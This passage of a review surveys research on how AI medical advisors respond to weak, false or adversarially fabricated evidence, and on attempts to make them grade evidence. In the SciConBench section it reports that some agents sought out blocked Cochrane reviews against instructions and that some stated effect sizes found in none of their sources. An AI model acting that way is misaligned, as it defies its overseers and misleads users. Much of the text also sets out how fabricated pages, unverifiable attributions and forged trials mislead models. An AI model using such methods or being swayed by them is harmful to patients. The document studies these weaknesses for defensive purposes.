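| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 4.07 |
| Llama3-8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning on | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning off | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.36 |

Wan and colleagues report that scores rose by an average of 93.0%. Scores on the hard claims rose by 1.3 to 2.0 points, so the increase is large even allowing for the way percentages exaggerate changes from a low starting score. If a score of 3 or below counts as rejecting a claim, GPT-5 rejected 95% of the hard claims when they were presented alone and 26% when they were presented with the revised evidence. A single revised piece of evidence raised GPT-5's score by 85%.

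The first drafts, which read like casual social media comments, had little effect on the models and made three of them more sceptical. So the models distinguished between evidence that looked poor and evidence that looked good. The revised pieces were longer, did not conflict with well-known facts, and more often included dates and the names of news outlets. It is unclear from the experiment which of these changes mattered. Wan, Wallace and Klein had found no benefit from adding references, but their models had to choose between two pages, while the models in the MISBELIEF test saw only one side and could reject it.

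Reasoning made Qwen-turbo more credulous, raising its scores by 23.1%, perhaps because elaborating on premises makes a coherent story easier to accept. Qwen2.5-72B ended with higher scores than Qwen2.5-32B, but its scores were already higher before it was given any evidence, and they then rose by 1.3 points, compared with 1.8 for the smaller model. The table therefore doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that larger models can be more susceptible. Subject matter made a clearer difference. With revised evidence, GPT-5 scored hard claims at 3.21 in health and 4.08 in sport.

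The researchers had GPT-5 generate 800 everyday questions related to the claims, such as whether to get vaccinated. The false evidence also changed the model's advice on 29% of them. The researchers had picked only claims on which the evidence had already misled GPT-5, so the rate for all claims would probably be lower. Most of the advice stayed the same even though the model's belief had shifted.

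A shift in belief can be reasonable. If astronomers really had said this on national television, that would be some reason to expect trouble with phone signals, and the models could not look up the broadcast. The test also lacked a comparison with true claims and genuine reports of the same kind, so it cannot show how far a sensible reader's belief should have shifted. It does show that about 50 words of unverifiable attribution can strongly influence the models.

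### A warning that could apply to true evidence

Wan and colleagues propose a remedy called Deceptive Intent Shielding. A second model, the analyst, reads the claim and the evidence, explains how the evidence might change people's beliefs, and writes a warning. The first model then reads the warning before the evidence. This lowered belief in the false claims by 8.4% to 40.9%, depending on the models involved. GPT-4.1 was the best analyst, with an average reduction of 31.8% compared with 11.0% for Qwen2.5-72B, but GPT-4.1 had also written the evidence. For GPT-5 on the hard claims, warnings from GPT-4.1 lowered the belief score from 3.91 to 2.81, still well above the 1.94 it gave the claims without evidence.

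The analyst is told to give a warning if the evidence implies that the claim is true, which is a problem because sound evidence does that too. To show that models can detect deceptive intent, the researchers asked GPT-5 to classify the evidence, and it labelled about 99% as supporting the claim, but a well-run trial would get the same label. The researchers never tested the remedy on true claims, so it may lower belief in all claims, including true ones.

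A warning helps an advisor only if it appears more often on false evidence than on sound evidence. If it appears equally often on both, its likelihood ratio is 1, the same as for eloquence. Quality appraisal has an advantage because strong and weak evidence tend to differ on questions such as whether a study had a comparison group.

### Trials of toasters and poisons

The MISBELIEF evidence consists of short reports, whereas *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the kind of document that a GRADE assessor reads. The researchers took 203 clinical questions from Cochrane reviews, each with the randomised trials needed to answer it. They replaced the treatment's name throughout with an invented word such as "blirbex", an unrelated medicine, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a poison or illegal drug, but left the methods and results unchanged.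 Nine models then had to say whether the outcome was higher, lower or no different with the treatment, or whether this was uncertain.

The models chose "uncertain" more often for the substituted treatments when they saw only the question than when they also saw the trials. With the trials, they answered much as they had for the real treatments. One model questioned a trial that used cocaine as part of an HIV regimen, but another decided that "SIM card" might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material, and a third calculated the result for "the ladder arm" without comment. For the poisons and illegal drugs, up to 80% of the answers based on trials did not flag a problem.

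Mo and colleagues tried several ways of making the models inspect the evidence first:

- Telling the model that it was an experienced clinician and Cochrane reviewer made no difference.
- Telling it to be sceptical helped a little. Even so, no model's rate of "uncertain" answers was as much as 13 percentage points higher for the substituted treatments than for the real ones.
- Having Gemini 2.5 Flash flag implausible or dangerous evidence beforehand made two other models mention the problem more often in their reasoning. They became slightly more uncertain, but still tended to follow the trials.
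- Having those two models answer from memory first, and then showing them that answer beside the trials, had similarly small effects.

The last two tests used only small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and larger ones might make better use of a flag. A preliminary test in *ConflictScore* (2026) also found little benefit from asking a model for a general assessment of each document's trustworthiness before it rewrote its answers. The model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

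The internal activity of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, suggests why a prior warning might lose its effect. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from this activity whether the model was processing a word as a medical treatment or as an ordinary object, then followed the word "toaster" through a set of altered trials. The model processed it as an object at first, but consistently processed it as a treatment after about six mentions. Random sentences from other trials, with "toaster" inserted, did not have this effect. This result covers only one word in one model, but it fits the finding that models showed signs of doubt and then followed the evidence anyway.

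The models' answers were partly defensible, because the questions began "Given these studies" and a literal reader would report what the studies found. For the invented words, following the trials was even correct. A drug that reached the market after a model's training has a name as unfamiliar to the model as "blirbex", and an advisor that dismissed its trials for that reason would be useless for new treatments.

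### Helpful and harmful pages in different mixes

An advisor that searches the web usually reads several pages at once, and some may be right while others are wrong. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) measured how such mixtures affect models' answers. They used health questions with known answers from TREC, a long-running series of tests for search systems. TREC's human assessors had marked real web pages as helpful or harmful, and the researchers added false pages written by language models. An answer counted as correct if it matched the known answer on whether the treatment works.

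The table shows accuracy on 27 neutrally worded general health questions, with no page or one page in the input. The last column is for pages that a language model wrote from scratch to argue for the wrong answer.

| Model | No page | Helpful page | Harmful real page | Fabricated page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 98.2% | 37.7% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% | 2.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4% | 97.4% | 36.0% | 0.9% |
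| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.0% | 92.6% | 33.7% | 1.3% |
| Phi-4 | 66.7% | 96.5% | 34.8% | 2.2% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 81.6% | 93.9% | 38.3% | 0.4% |

The figures without a page rest on only 27 answers per model, so small differences between models in that column mean little. The effect of the fabricated pages is far too large to be chance. GPT-4.1 answered most of these questions correctly without a page, but almost always answered incorrectly after reading a fabricated one. When the false pages only reworded existing harmful ones, it was still right about 60% of the time. The models also resisted false pages better on 22 questions about covid-19, where GPT-4.1 was right 19.2% of the time after reading a page fabricated from scratch. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest this is because developers trained the models more thoroughly against pandemic misinformation.

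Adding a page with correct information helped, but GPT-4.1 still got more than half the answers wrong. When the question was worded in favour of the right answer and the model was given only a fabricated page, it was right 1.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 39.1% when the helpful page came before the fabricated one and to 45.0% when it came after, so the order made little difference.

The proportion of false passages mattered more. The researchers also gave GPT-4.1 sets of ten passages. When eight were helpful and two false, accuracy was at or near 100%. When eight came from fabricated pages and two were helpful, it fell to 4.35%, even with favourable wording. The majority always came first in these sets, so position may have contributed, but the model seems largely to have followed the majority. In another test, a standard ranking program chose the ten passages by relevance, the same property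 that Wan, Wallace and Klein had found to sway models. Fabricated pages made up about 77% of the collection but 94% of the passages chosen, and accuracy with neutral wording was 13.0%.

The wording of the question also affected accuracy. For a treatment that does not work, the user in the favourable version said they had heard the claim and did not believe it. In the unfavourable version, the user said their doctor had recommended the treatment and asked how it worked. Without any page, GPT-4.1 was right 92.5% of the time with favourable wording, 88.9% with neutral wording and 66.7% with unfavourable wording. One helpful page reduced the gap between favourable and unfavourable wording to about 4 percentage points (97.4% against 93.0%). With a harmful page, accuracy was 50.9% with favourable wording and 32.6% with unfavourable wording.

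### Following documents or trusting memory

These results leave designers with a trade-off. An advisor that follows its documents will follow false ones too, but if it relies on its memory instead, it will miss new findings and keep its old mistakes. Ignoring a helpful page would have lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy by 27 percentage points.

The figures from Amirshahi and colleagues allow a rough calculation of when reading is worth the risk. Suppose an advisor reads one page per question, and a share *p* of the pages it finds are helpful while the rest are harmful real pages. For GPT-4.1, reading beats memory when

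98.2*p* + 37.7(1 − *p*) > 88.9

which means that *p* must be above about 85%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, which knew fewer of the answers, 56% would be enough. So the more a model already knows, the cleaner its sources have to be before they improve its answers. These were old questions, however, with answers that the models could have learned in training. On a treatment whose first trials came out last month, memory has little to offer, and the threshold would be much lower.

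Quality appraisal could ease the problem by raising *p*. If half of the pages were harmful, a filter that kept 90% of the helpful ones would have to reject about 84% of the harmful ones for GPT-4.1 to answer better with the pages than without them. The filter should also remove the rejected pages from the input, because when Mo and colleagues left flagged trials in, the models' answers still followed them.

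### How the false documents would fare under GRADE

None of these experiments gave a model GRADE's criteria, but the documents they used suggest what ratings the criteria would have produced. The MISBELIEF documents would be the easiest to identify as weak evidence. Most only report that somebody said or found something, with no comparison group, results or confidence interval to assess. For a health claim, such a report would support very low certainty at best, even if it names a respectable outlet. Many true news reports would get the same rating, so grading would leave the advisor undecided about the claim and would not show that it is false.

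A fabricated page could receive a much higher grade if it described a trial. A forger who knows what an advisor looks for can invent sound randomisation, complete follow-up, patients who exactly match those in the question, and a narrow confidence interval, which would satisfy the criteria for risk of bias, indirectness and imprecision. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), a benchmark of how models respond to conflicting evidence, raises the same concern about misleading descriptions of sources.

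Consistency with other studies is harder to fake, because the forger did not write them. A false trial of a well-studied treatment would stand out against the real ones if the advisor searched for them and compared results instead of counting pages. A lone false trial of a new treatment could pass this check, because there may be no other trials to compare it with. A small trial with a striking result might still raise suspicion of publication bias, but the forger can report a large one.

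The altered trials would be the hardest to catch because they describe real randomised trials and real results, with only the treatment changed. An assessor who applied RoB 2 mechanically would give a trial of toasters the same rating as the original drug trial, and GRADE has no separate criterion for whether a treatment could plausibly work. As a last step, Guyatt advises comparing the rating with one's overall impression, and a human expert would notice the absurdity then. An AI advisor that skipped this step could report high-certainty evidence for heroin as a treatment.

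Restoring the step would not be enough, because the models' impressions were unreliable once they had read the trials. A designer could instead have a model judge the treatment's plausibility before it sees any documents, when the models in this test were more likely to answer "uncertain". A poor score should prompt the advisor to check the trial's registration and the journal's own copy of the report, which would name the real drug. The score should not lower the grade, because a genuinely new drug might also score poorly.

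## MedEvidence: models given the same trials as Cochrane reviewers

Most weak evidence in medicine comes from real, honestly reported trials that were too small or too loosely run to settle the question. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026) tested models on this kind of evidence with a benchmark called MedEvidence. They also told the models to grade each study before answering, which comes close to directly testing whether grading rules would protect an AI advisor.

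The MedEvidence benchmark compares models with the reviewers of Cochrane, an international nonprofit whose volunteers write systematic reviews in a standard format and rate the certainty of their conclusions with GRADE. It has 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews about whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. For each question, the models received the studies behind the reviewers' conclusion, but not the review itself, and had to choose one of five answers.

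| Correct answer | What the Cochrane reviewers had concluded |
|---|---|
| Higher, or lower | There is a difference, stated outright or with a qualifier such as "may" |
| No difference | There is no difference, or no significant one |
| Uncertain effect | They analysed data, but the uncertainty was too great to judge the effect |
| Insufficient data | No study had enough data for an analysis |

GRADE uses "may reduce" for low-certainty evidence. A model that answered "uncertain effect" where the reviewers wrote "may reduce" would be marked wrong, because the benchmark credits scepticism only when the reviewers declined to draw a conclusion.

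### Accuracy and certainty

The 25 models ranged from 7 billion to 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek V3 did best, with 62.4% of answers correct, and GPT-4.1 scored 60.4%. Without the studies, DeepSeek V3 scored only 32.4%, so its accuracy did not come simply from having memorized the reviews. Extra medical training did not help, and neither reasoning nor a size beyond 70 billion parameters consistently improved results.

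Three clinicians who spent about 10 minutes on each question averaged 71.7%. But they answered only 20 questions each, so their lead over the best models could be due to chance. They also disagreed fairly often, which suggests some questions are hard for anyone to answer in 10 minutes.

The models agreed with the reviewers more often when the reviewers had rated the evidence as more certain. They did worst when the correct answer was "uncertain effect". These two findings overlap, because reviewers mostly give that answer when certainty is very low. The models often chose "no difference" when they should have chosen "uncertain effect". For a patient, "no difference" means that the choice of treatment doesn't matter for that outcome, while "uncertain effect" means that it might matter a great deal.

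DeepSeek V3 was also more accurate when the individual studies supported the review's answer. It was right 92% of the time when every study did and 41% of the time when none did. The model itself had judged which answer each study supported, so the comparison is partly circular for questions with a single study. Two clinicians who made the same judgement for 50 questions each agreed with the model 74% of the time.

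A review can reach an answer that none of its studies supports alone, either because the reviewers are sceptical of the studies or because they pool the results. For a question about resuscitation by untrained bystanders, three trials compared continuous chest compressions with compressions interrupted for rescue breaths. None found a significant difference in survival, and a model answered "no difference". The reviewers pooled the trials and found 21% better survival with continuous compressions, with a confidence interval from 1% to 46%. The model failed because it did not combine the numbers, and more scepticism would not have helped.

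### Early HIV treatment

The other reason is that reviewers discount a study's result. Polzak and colleagues illustrate this with a question about people with HIV and a cryptococcal infection, which is caused by a fungus. Antiretroviral drugs let the immune system recover, but it can then react so strongly to the fungus that the patient gets worse. Doctors call this immune reconstitution inflammatory syndrome (IRIS). *Recent advances in managing HIV-associated cryptococcal meningitis* reports that IRIS affects 15% to 20% of patients with cryptococcal meningitis who start antiretroviral treatment. The question was whether starting the drugs early makes IRIS more common than starting them later.

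The model received two studies on the risk of immune reconstitution inflammatory syndrome (IRIS). One found no statistically significant difference, and the other found a significantly higher risk with early treatment. The model reported both results correctly and concluded that the risk was higher. The Cochrane reviewers answered "uncertain effect" because there had been very few cases of IRIS, the confidence intervals were wide, and the people who diagnosed it knew when each patient had started treatment. The reviewers also noted that the diagnosis can be very subjective.

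Under GRADE, reviewers have reason to rate this evidence down for imprecision, because there were few cases, and for risk of bias, because the diagnosis was unblinded. An assessor who expects early treatment to cause IRIS may diagnose it more readily in patients treated early. This could produce a significant result even if timing made no difference, so the result has a lower likelihood ratio. The model seems to have relied on the p-value, which does not account for this bias.

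The advice to delay treatment may still be right. *Recent advances* describes a Cochrane review of four trials with 294 adults, in which early treatment raised the risk of death by 42% (confidence interval 2% to 97%). An assessor's expectations can hardly influence whether a patient has died. An advisor that graded each outcome separately could recommend waiting because of the deaths, while saying that the effect on IRIS is uncertain.

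The researchers found similar errors in the answers they examined one by one. The last column leaves out a model that never gave a valid answer.

| Question | Model's answer | Reviewers' answer | Models correct, of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doxepin or placebo for fatigue in Parkinson's disease | DeepSeek R1: lower, because one trial gave p = 0.02 | Insufficient data, because the trial had 12 patients | 0 |
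| Methylphenidate or placebo for fatigue in Parkinson's disease | DeepSeek V3: lower, because fatigue fell significantly only on the drug | No difference, when the two groups are compared directly | 0 |
| Daily covid-19 tests at school or 10 days' isolation | DeepSeek V3: no difference in infections | Uncertain effect, because many test results were missing and the interval was wide | 0 |
| Restricted or goal-directed fluids during surgery | GPT-4.1: no difference in major complications, because no trial found a significant one | Uncertain effect, because the trials were flawed, imprecise and indirect | 1 |

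In one of the fluid trials, 15% of patients on restricted fluids had major complications, compared with 5% of the others (p = 0.27). The trial was too small to distinguish a threefold difference from chance, so it is weak evidence that no difference exists. The covid-19 answer also relied on indirect evidence, because the question was about all test-confirmed infections and DeepSeek V3 answered with the rate of symptomatic ones.

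DeepSeek V3 sometimes identified weak evidence. It was the only model to answer correctly on a bowel disease of newborns, where the single trial had 87 infants and two cases, and it cited the small sample as the reason for uncertainty. But it also wrongly answered "uncertain effect" on whether a device that closes a hole in the heart reduces strokes. Three trials had found no significant reduction in their main analyses, and the reviewers concluded that there was no difference. DeepSeek V3 gave its answer because a secondary analysis in one trial had favoured the device.

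### Telling models to grade the studies

Models might handle weak evidence badly because nobody has told them how to treat it. To test this, Polzak and colleagues wrote an "expert-guided" prompt with two steps. In the first, the model acted as the author of a Cochrane review who was "assessing risks of bias", read one article at a time and wrote down four things:

- the study design, with a level of evidence and a grade of recommendation
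- the number of participants and who they were
- a summary of the main findings
- a possible answer to the question.

In the second step, the model read these notes on all the articles and chose one of the five answers. The prompt included a table for assigning the grades, shortened here.

| Grade | Type of study |
|---|---|
| A | Systematic reviews of randomised trials; single randomised trials with narrow confidence intervals |
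| B | Cohort studies, case-control studies and systematic reviews of either; low-quality randomised trials |
| C | Case series and case reports; low-quality cohort or case-control studies |
| D | Expert opinion |

The researchers ran this prompt on 23 of the 25 models. Accuracy depended on the certainty of the evidence, as it had with the basic prompt. The five models that had done worst improved, but several of the best got worse, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy dropped by nearly 20%. Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models' lack of scepticism persists even when they are prompted to consider study design, population and level of evidence.

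This is evidence against the simplest way of giving an advisor grading rules, which is to paste them into its instructions. It is weaker evidence against GRADE itself, because the table in the prompt grades one study at a time, mainly by study design, whereas GRADE rates the whole body of evidence on each outcome. Cochrane reviews of treatments rest mostly on randomised trials, so most of the studies would get an A or a B. The doxepin trial, with 12 patients, should get a B, the same grade as a good cohort study. The prompt mentions risk of bias but has no signalling questions about blinding or missing data, which were among the reviewers' reasons in the IRIS and covid-19 examples.

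The second step also gives no rule for using the grades. A model could mark a trial as low quality, repeat its result as the answer and still have followed every instruction. Wan, Wallace and Klein had found that models' ratings of how convincing a text was had little to do with whether the models followed it. A stricter design would make the answer depend on the grade, for example by having a program reject "higher" or "lower" when the rating is very low. Some newer systems do the grading in separate components, which makes such a rule easier to enforce.

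The fall in DeepSeek V3's accuracy is hard to interpret because the prompt changed several things at once. In the second step the model had only its own notes, not the articles, and it may have left out numbers it needed to compare the trials. It may also have become more sceptical and answered "uncertain effect" where the reviewers had written "may reduce", which would be scored as wrong. Accuracy alone cannot separate these explanations. A better experiment would keep the articles in the input, change only the grading rules, and count how often each model answered "uncertain effect" when the reviewers did and when they did not.

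### Abstracts and honest trials

Some of the disagreement with the reviewers may come from missing information. The 284 questions draw on 329 articles, and the researchers had the full text of only 114. For the rest, the models read only abstracts, so they could not discount a trial for a flaw that was missing from its abstract.

When models were given either the abstract or the full text for the same questions, the best models usually did better with the full text, and DeepSeek R1 gained 4.8 percentage points. DeepSeek V3 was right on 64% of the questions that came only with abstracts and 46% of those that came only with full articles, but these were different questions, so the gap does not show that more text lowers accuracy. Full text did not guarantee a proper appraisal. DeepSeek V3 had the whole article on covid-19 tests in schools but did not mention the missing results.

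MedEvidence also contains no planted claims. Polzak and colleagues took every source from the reviews' lists of studies, so the benchmark measures whether models discount honest but weak trials, not whether good writing makes a weak trial more convincing. The researchers suspect that the style of scientific papers sways models too easily, and cite the doxepin answer as an example, but they did not vary the style to check.

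### Widely cited reviews

An advisor that answers from memory can also be less accurate on less cited reviews. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (Wang and Chen, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 on questions based on about 8,500 Cochrane abstracts, without showing them the abstracts. GPT-5 answered 59.1% of the questions from the least cited reviews correctly, compared with 79.1% from the most cited. Each doubling of a review's citations was associated with roughly 30% higher odds of a correct answer.

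The age of the reviews does not explain this, because accuracy did not rise steadily with age. Wang and Chen think models learn the findings of influential reviews more reliably, which is plausible, since other texts repeat those findings more often. The kind of answer could also explain part of the effect. GPT-5 did much better when the answer was "yes" than when it was "no evidence", and reviews that find a clear benefit may attract more citations.

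A model's memory is less reliable for questions that few people have written about. Citation counts are a poor substitute for certainty ratings, because a review can be famous for finding that the evidence was poor. When Wang and Chen gave the models the correct abstract, accuracy rose above 90%, so an advisor that finds the right review can make up for most of the weakness in its memory. Both models were worse at identifying the quality of the evidence than at answering the question.

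### SciConBench and newer agents

The models in MedEvidence date from 2024 and 2025 and did not have to find the studies themselves. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, gave newer systems the whole task. By October 2026, their benchmark, SciConBench, had 9,214 questions taken from Cochrane reviews. For each question, an agent searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a one-paragraph conclusion.

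The agents' instructions already contain a short version of the grading rules. They tell the agent to give more weight to higher-quality evidence and to describe its strengths and limitations, such as risk of bias, imprecision and inconsistency. Those are three of GRADE's five reasons for rating evidence down. The researchers did not run the agents without these instructions, so the results cannot show how much the instructions helped.

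A filter removes Cochrane's reviews from the search results and from the pages that agents open, to stop agents from copying the answer. Jung's blog post *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* explains that this turned out to be necessary because some agents looked for the reviews despite being instructed not to.

A language model then splits each conclusion into single facts and compares them with the review. Precision rewards facts that the review supports and penalises contradictions:

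precision = share of facts supported × (1 − share of facts contradicted)

Recall is the share of the reviewers' conclusions that the agent's paragraph covers. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1.

| System | Cochrane reviews | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Blocked | 0.440 | 0.450 | 0.411 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Blocked | 0.264 | 0.481 | 0.312 |
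| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Blocked | 0.300 | 0.372 | 0.299 |
| o3-deep-research | Blocked | 0.441 | 0.342 | 0.337 |
| o3-deep-research | Available | 0.628 | 0.483 | 0.508 |
| OpenEvidence | Available | 0.580 | 0.541 | 0.522 |
| Google AI Overview | Available | 0.508 | 0.367 | 0.384 |

The first three rows come from a September 2026 update that used 185 recent reviews. The other rows use an earlier set of 268, so small differences between the two groups mean little, but GPT-6.1 Sol's lead is large enough to suggest real progress. The project's dashboard, SciConBench (2026), adds the latest models from seven laboratories every month.

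These scores understate how accurate the conclusions are, because a fact that the review does not mention counts against precision even if it is true. With the reviews blocked, o3-deep-research contradicted the review at least once in 73% of its conclusions, but its conclusions averaged about 30 facts, and only 6% of the individual facts were contradictions. The reviewers' own conclusions score 0.95, so a high score is possible, but nobody has measured how well an independent expert would do.

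The kinds of error matter more here than the scores, and overstated certainty is a common one. Gemini 3 Pro wrote that "high-quality evidence" supported using the DASH diet, which aims to lower blood pressure, to prevent cardiovascular disease. The Cochrane review rated that evidence as low to very low because the trials were small, short and at high risk of bias. Agents also understated certainty, describing evidence of high or moderate certainty as low. Jung and colleagues read 20 of the agents' logs and found errors in weighing or combining the evidence in 18 and errors in finding or choosing sources in 6. Some agents reported exact effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources. These examples come from a small sample and do not show how often GPT-6.1 Sol overstates weak evidence.

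Outside a benchmark, an advisor should look for the Cochrane review, because experts have already graded the evidence in it. Access to the reviews raised the F1 score of o3-deep-research from 0.337 to 0.508. But some agents told the user that a treatment worked even after retrieving a review in which the reviewers called the evidence insufficient or very uncertain. OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, could also find the reviews, but about half of its conclusions contradicted them at least once. Jung and colleagues suggest training models to keep the reviewers' wording about certainty. A developer could also have a separate program compare the certainty stated in the answer with the rating in the review, which is much easier than grading the trials.

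## How reliably models and people assign evidence grades

If experts have already reviewed a question, an AI advisor can use their rating of the evidence. Many claims have no such review, so the advisor would have to grade the evidence itself. That grade will limit a weak claim's influence only if it follows from the evidence and different graders would assign roughly the same one. Neither language models nor trained people meet that standard well.

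### Asking a model to grade a bare claim

The simplest approach is to ask a model how strong the evidence for a claim is. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) tested this on 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. The test used 20,611 short medical claims, each with an evidence grade of high, moderate, low or very low. Each prompt contained one claim, and the model had to reply with one of the four grades.

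The median model chose the correct grade 22% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Including eight graded examples in the prompt did not improve this. The stated grades also did not put the claims in roughly the right order. Their rank correlation with the true grades, on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.03 without the examples and 0.08 with them.

A model's internal activity may contain information that its answers do not. To look for it, Tayebi Arasteh used a simple classifier called a linear probe. As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. For each grade, the probe multiplies these numbers by a set of weights and adds up the results to get a score. It then picks the grade with the highest score. Tayebi Arasteh fitted the weights using 14,425 claims with known grades and left the language model unchanged. If the probe can then grade new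 claims correctly, the numbers must contain information that correlates with the grade, whether or not the model uses it.

On 3,093 new claims, the probes had a median accuracy of 47%, about 25 percentage points higher than that of the models' own answers. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models carry a signal about evidence strength that their answers do not express.

Always answering "low" would have scored 48.5%, slightly more than the probes' 47%, because 1,501 of the new claims had that grade. The probes did detect some differences between grades, though. Given one claim with a particular grade and one without it, they scored the claim with that grade higher about 72% of the time, where chance is 50%.

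When prompted without examples, six of the 22 models gave no usable grades, meaning that either fewer than half of their answers contained a recognisable grade or more than 80% of their grades were the same. Tayebi Arasteh left these models out and argues that doing so, if anything, understates the gap between probes and answers. That need not be true, because the rule would also exclude a model that always answered "low", and such a model would have scored higher than the median probe.

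### What the probe was reading

A classifier that counted words and letter sequences, without a language model, outperformed the probes by 78.9 to 71.8 on the same measure, and adding the models' internal activity to it lowered its score. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave the best probe, and models trained for reasoning gave the worst, which would be surprising if the probes were detecting an understanding of research methods. The signal also depended on the grading framework. Probes trained on claims from two of the three frameworks performed at chance on the third.

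The probes were therefore mostly detecting vocabulary. Tayebi Arasteh still suggests placing a probe or a plain text classifier between a model and its users to flag weakly supported claims. The probes' flags were right 71% of the time, but 73% of the claims were weak, so flagging every claim would have been right slightly more often. A flag that depends on wording is also a poor defence against persuasive text, because anyone can rewrite a weak claim in the vocabulary of a strong one.

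The models' poor answers are less damning than they seem, because the models were given only a sentence, with no study design or risk-of-bias assessment. A GRADE assessor could not have rated the claim from that sentence either. Most of the grades were also impossible to know. Trialstreamer, an automatically maintained database of randomised trials, supplied 19,870 of the claims. Tayebi Arasteh ranked these trials by the database's risk-of-bias score and called the top band moderate, the middle band low and the bottom band very low, so a claim's grade depended on which other trials were in the collection. Only 122 claims came from the US Preventive Services Task Force, whose published grades a model might have memorised.

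This test therefore measured recall and guesswork rather than appraisal. Its results are a good reason not to ask a model for a grade when the studies are not in its input. The test did not include closed commercial models, which might have memorized more.

### Measuring agreement

To test appraisal, researchers give a model the report of a trial and compare its ratings with people's. They usually express the result as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

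kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. By convention, values up to 0.20 count as slight agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 as fair, 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial, and anything higher as almost perfect.

Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, provide figures for a worked example. They compared GPT-4o with Cochrane reviewers on 75 trials, using RoB 1, the predecessor of RoB 2. The reviewers had rated 12 trials as low risk, 10 as unclear and 53 as high. GPT-4o's totals were 24, 21 and 30. If the two sets of ratings had nothing to do with each other, they would match for

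(12 × 24 + 10 × 21 + 53 × 30) / 75² = 37.1%

of the trials. They actually matched for 38 of the 75, or 50.7%, which gives a kappa of about 0.22. GPT-4o rated 12 of the 53 high-risk trials as low risk. It had seen only the methods sections, however, while the reviewers could also consult full reports and protocols.

Kappa can look too low when nearly every trial gets the same rating. Suppose two assessors each rate 10 of 100 trials as high risk, but only 4 trials get that rating from both. They give the same rating to 88 trials, but they would be expected to match on 82 by chance, so kappa is only 0.33.

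Plain accuracy can also make a model look more reliable than it is. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, Lai, Lin and Liu (2026) turned RoB 2's decision trees into rules for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and ran the model twice on 29 trials. Across the five domains, it matched the Cochrane reviewers 73% of the time in the first run and 76% in the second. But the reviewers had rated 114 of the 145 domains as low risk, so answering "low risk" every time would have scored 79%. Kappa, calculated from the paper's counts, is 0.32 for the first run and 0.34 for the second.

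Lai and colleagues also examined why the model and the reviewers disagreed. In 19 of the 74 disagreements, the model and the reviewers had taken different facts from the trial report. In the other 55, they had found the same facts but judged them differently, so reading the reports more accurately would not resolve most of the disagreements.

### Models and people using RoB 2

The best comparison of models with people is *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026). The study used 50 trials, each from a different meta-analysis, and compared three RoB 2 ratings of each trial. One rating came from the reviewers who wrote the meta-analysis, one from a panel of three people who had not seen the reviewers' ratings, and one from OpenAI's o3, which received the full article.

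*Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on another 100 trials with RoB 2 and compared the results with ratings from meta-analyses in leading medical journals.

| RoB 2 ratings compared | Kappa, overall rating |
|---|---|
| o3 and the panel (Gandhi and colleagues) | 0.23 |
| o3 and the original reviewers (Gandhi and colleagues) | 0.14 |
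| The panel and the original reviewers (Gandhi and colleagues) | 0.36 |
| Members of the panel with one another (Gandhi and colleagues) | 0.56 |
| Four models and published reviews (Nyrhi and colleagues) | 0.06 to 0.13 |

The last row is not strictly comparable with the others because Gandhi and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses, such as "some concerns" versus "high risk", and Nyrhi and colleagues did not. The four models did better on RoB 1, at 0.27 to 0.39.

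The individual ratings that Gandhi and colleagues published are more informative than the kappas. The panel rated 11 of the 50 trials as high risk. The original reviewers gave that rating to 5 of those 11 and to 1 of the other 39. The model o3 also rated 5 of the 11 as high risk, but it gave the same rating to 12 of the other 39. If the panel is right, a "high risk" rating from o3 has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, the same as the eloquent case report in the earlier illustration. The ratio for the original reviewers is about 18, although that figure depends on a single false alarm. In the larger sample from Nyrhi and colleagues, the ratio for o3 is 2.5, which is better but still weak.

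Used as a filter, o3 would have rejected almost a third of the trials that the panel considered acceptable and kept more than half of those that the panel did not. An advisor that is too strict is still vulnerable to weak claims, because it marks down good and bad trials alike and so does little to lower a persuasive weak trial relative to a sound one.

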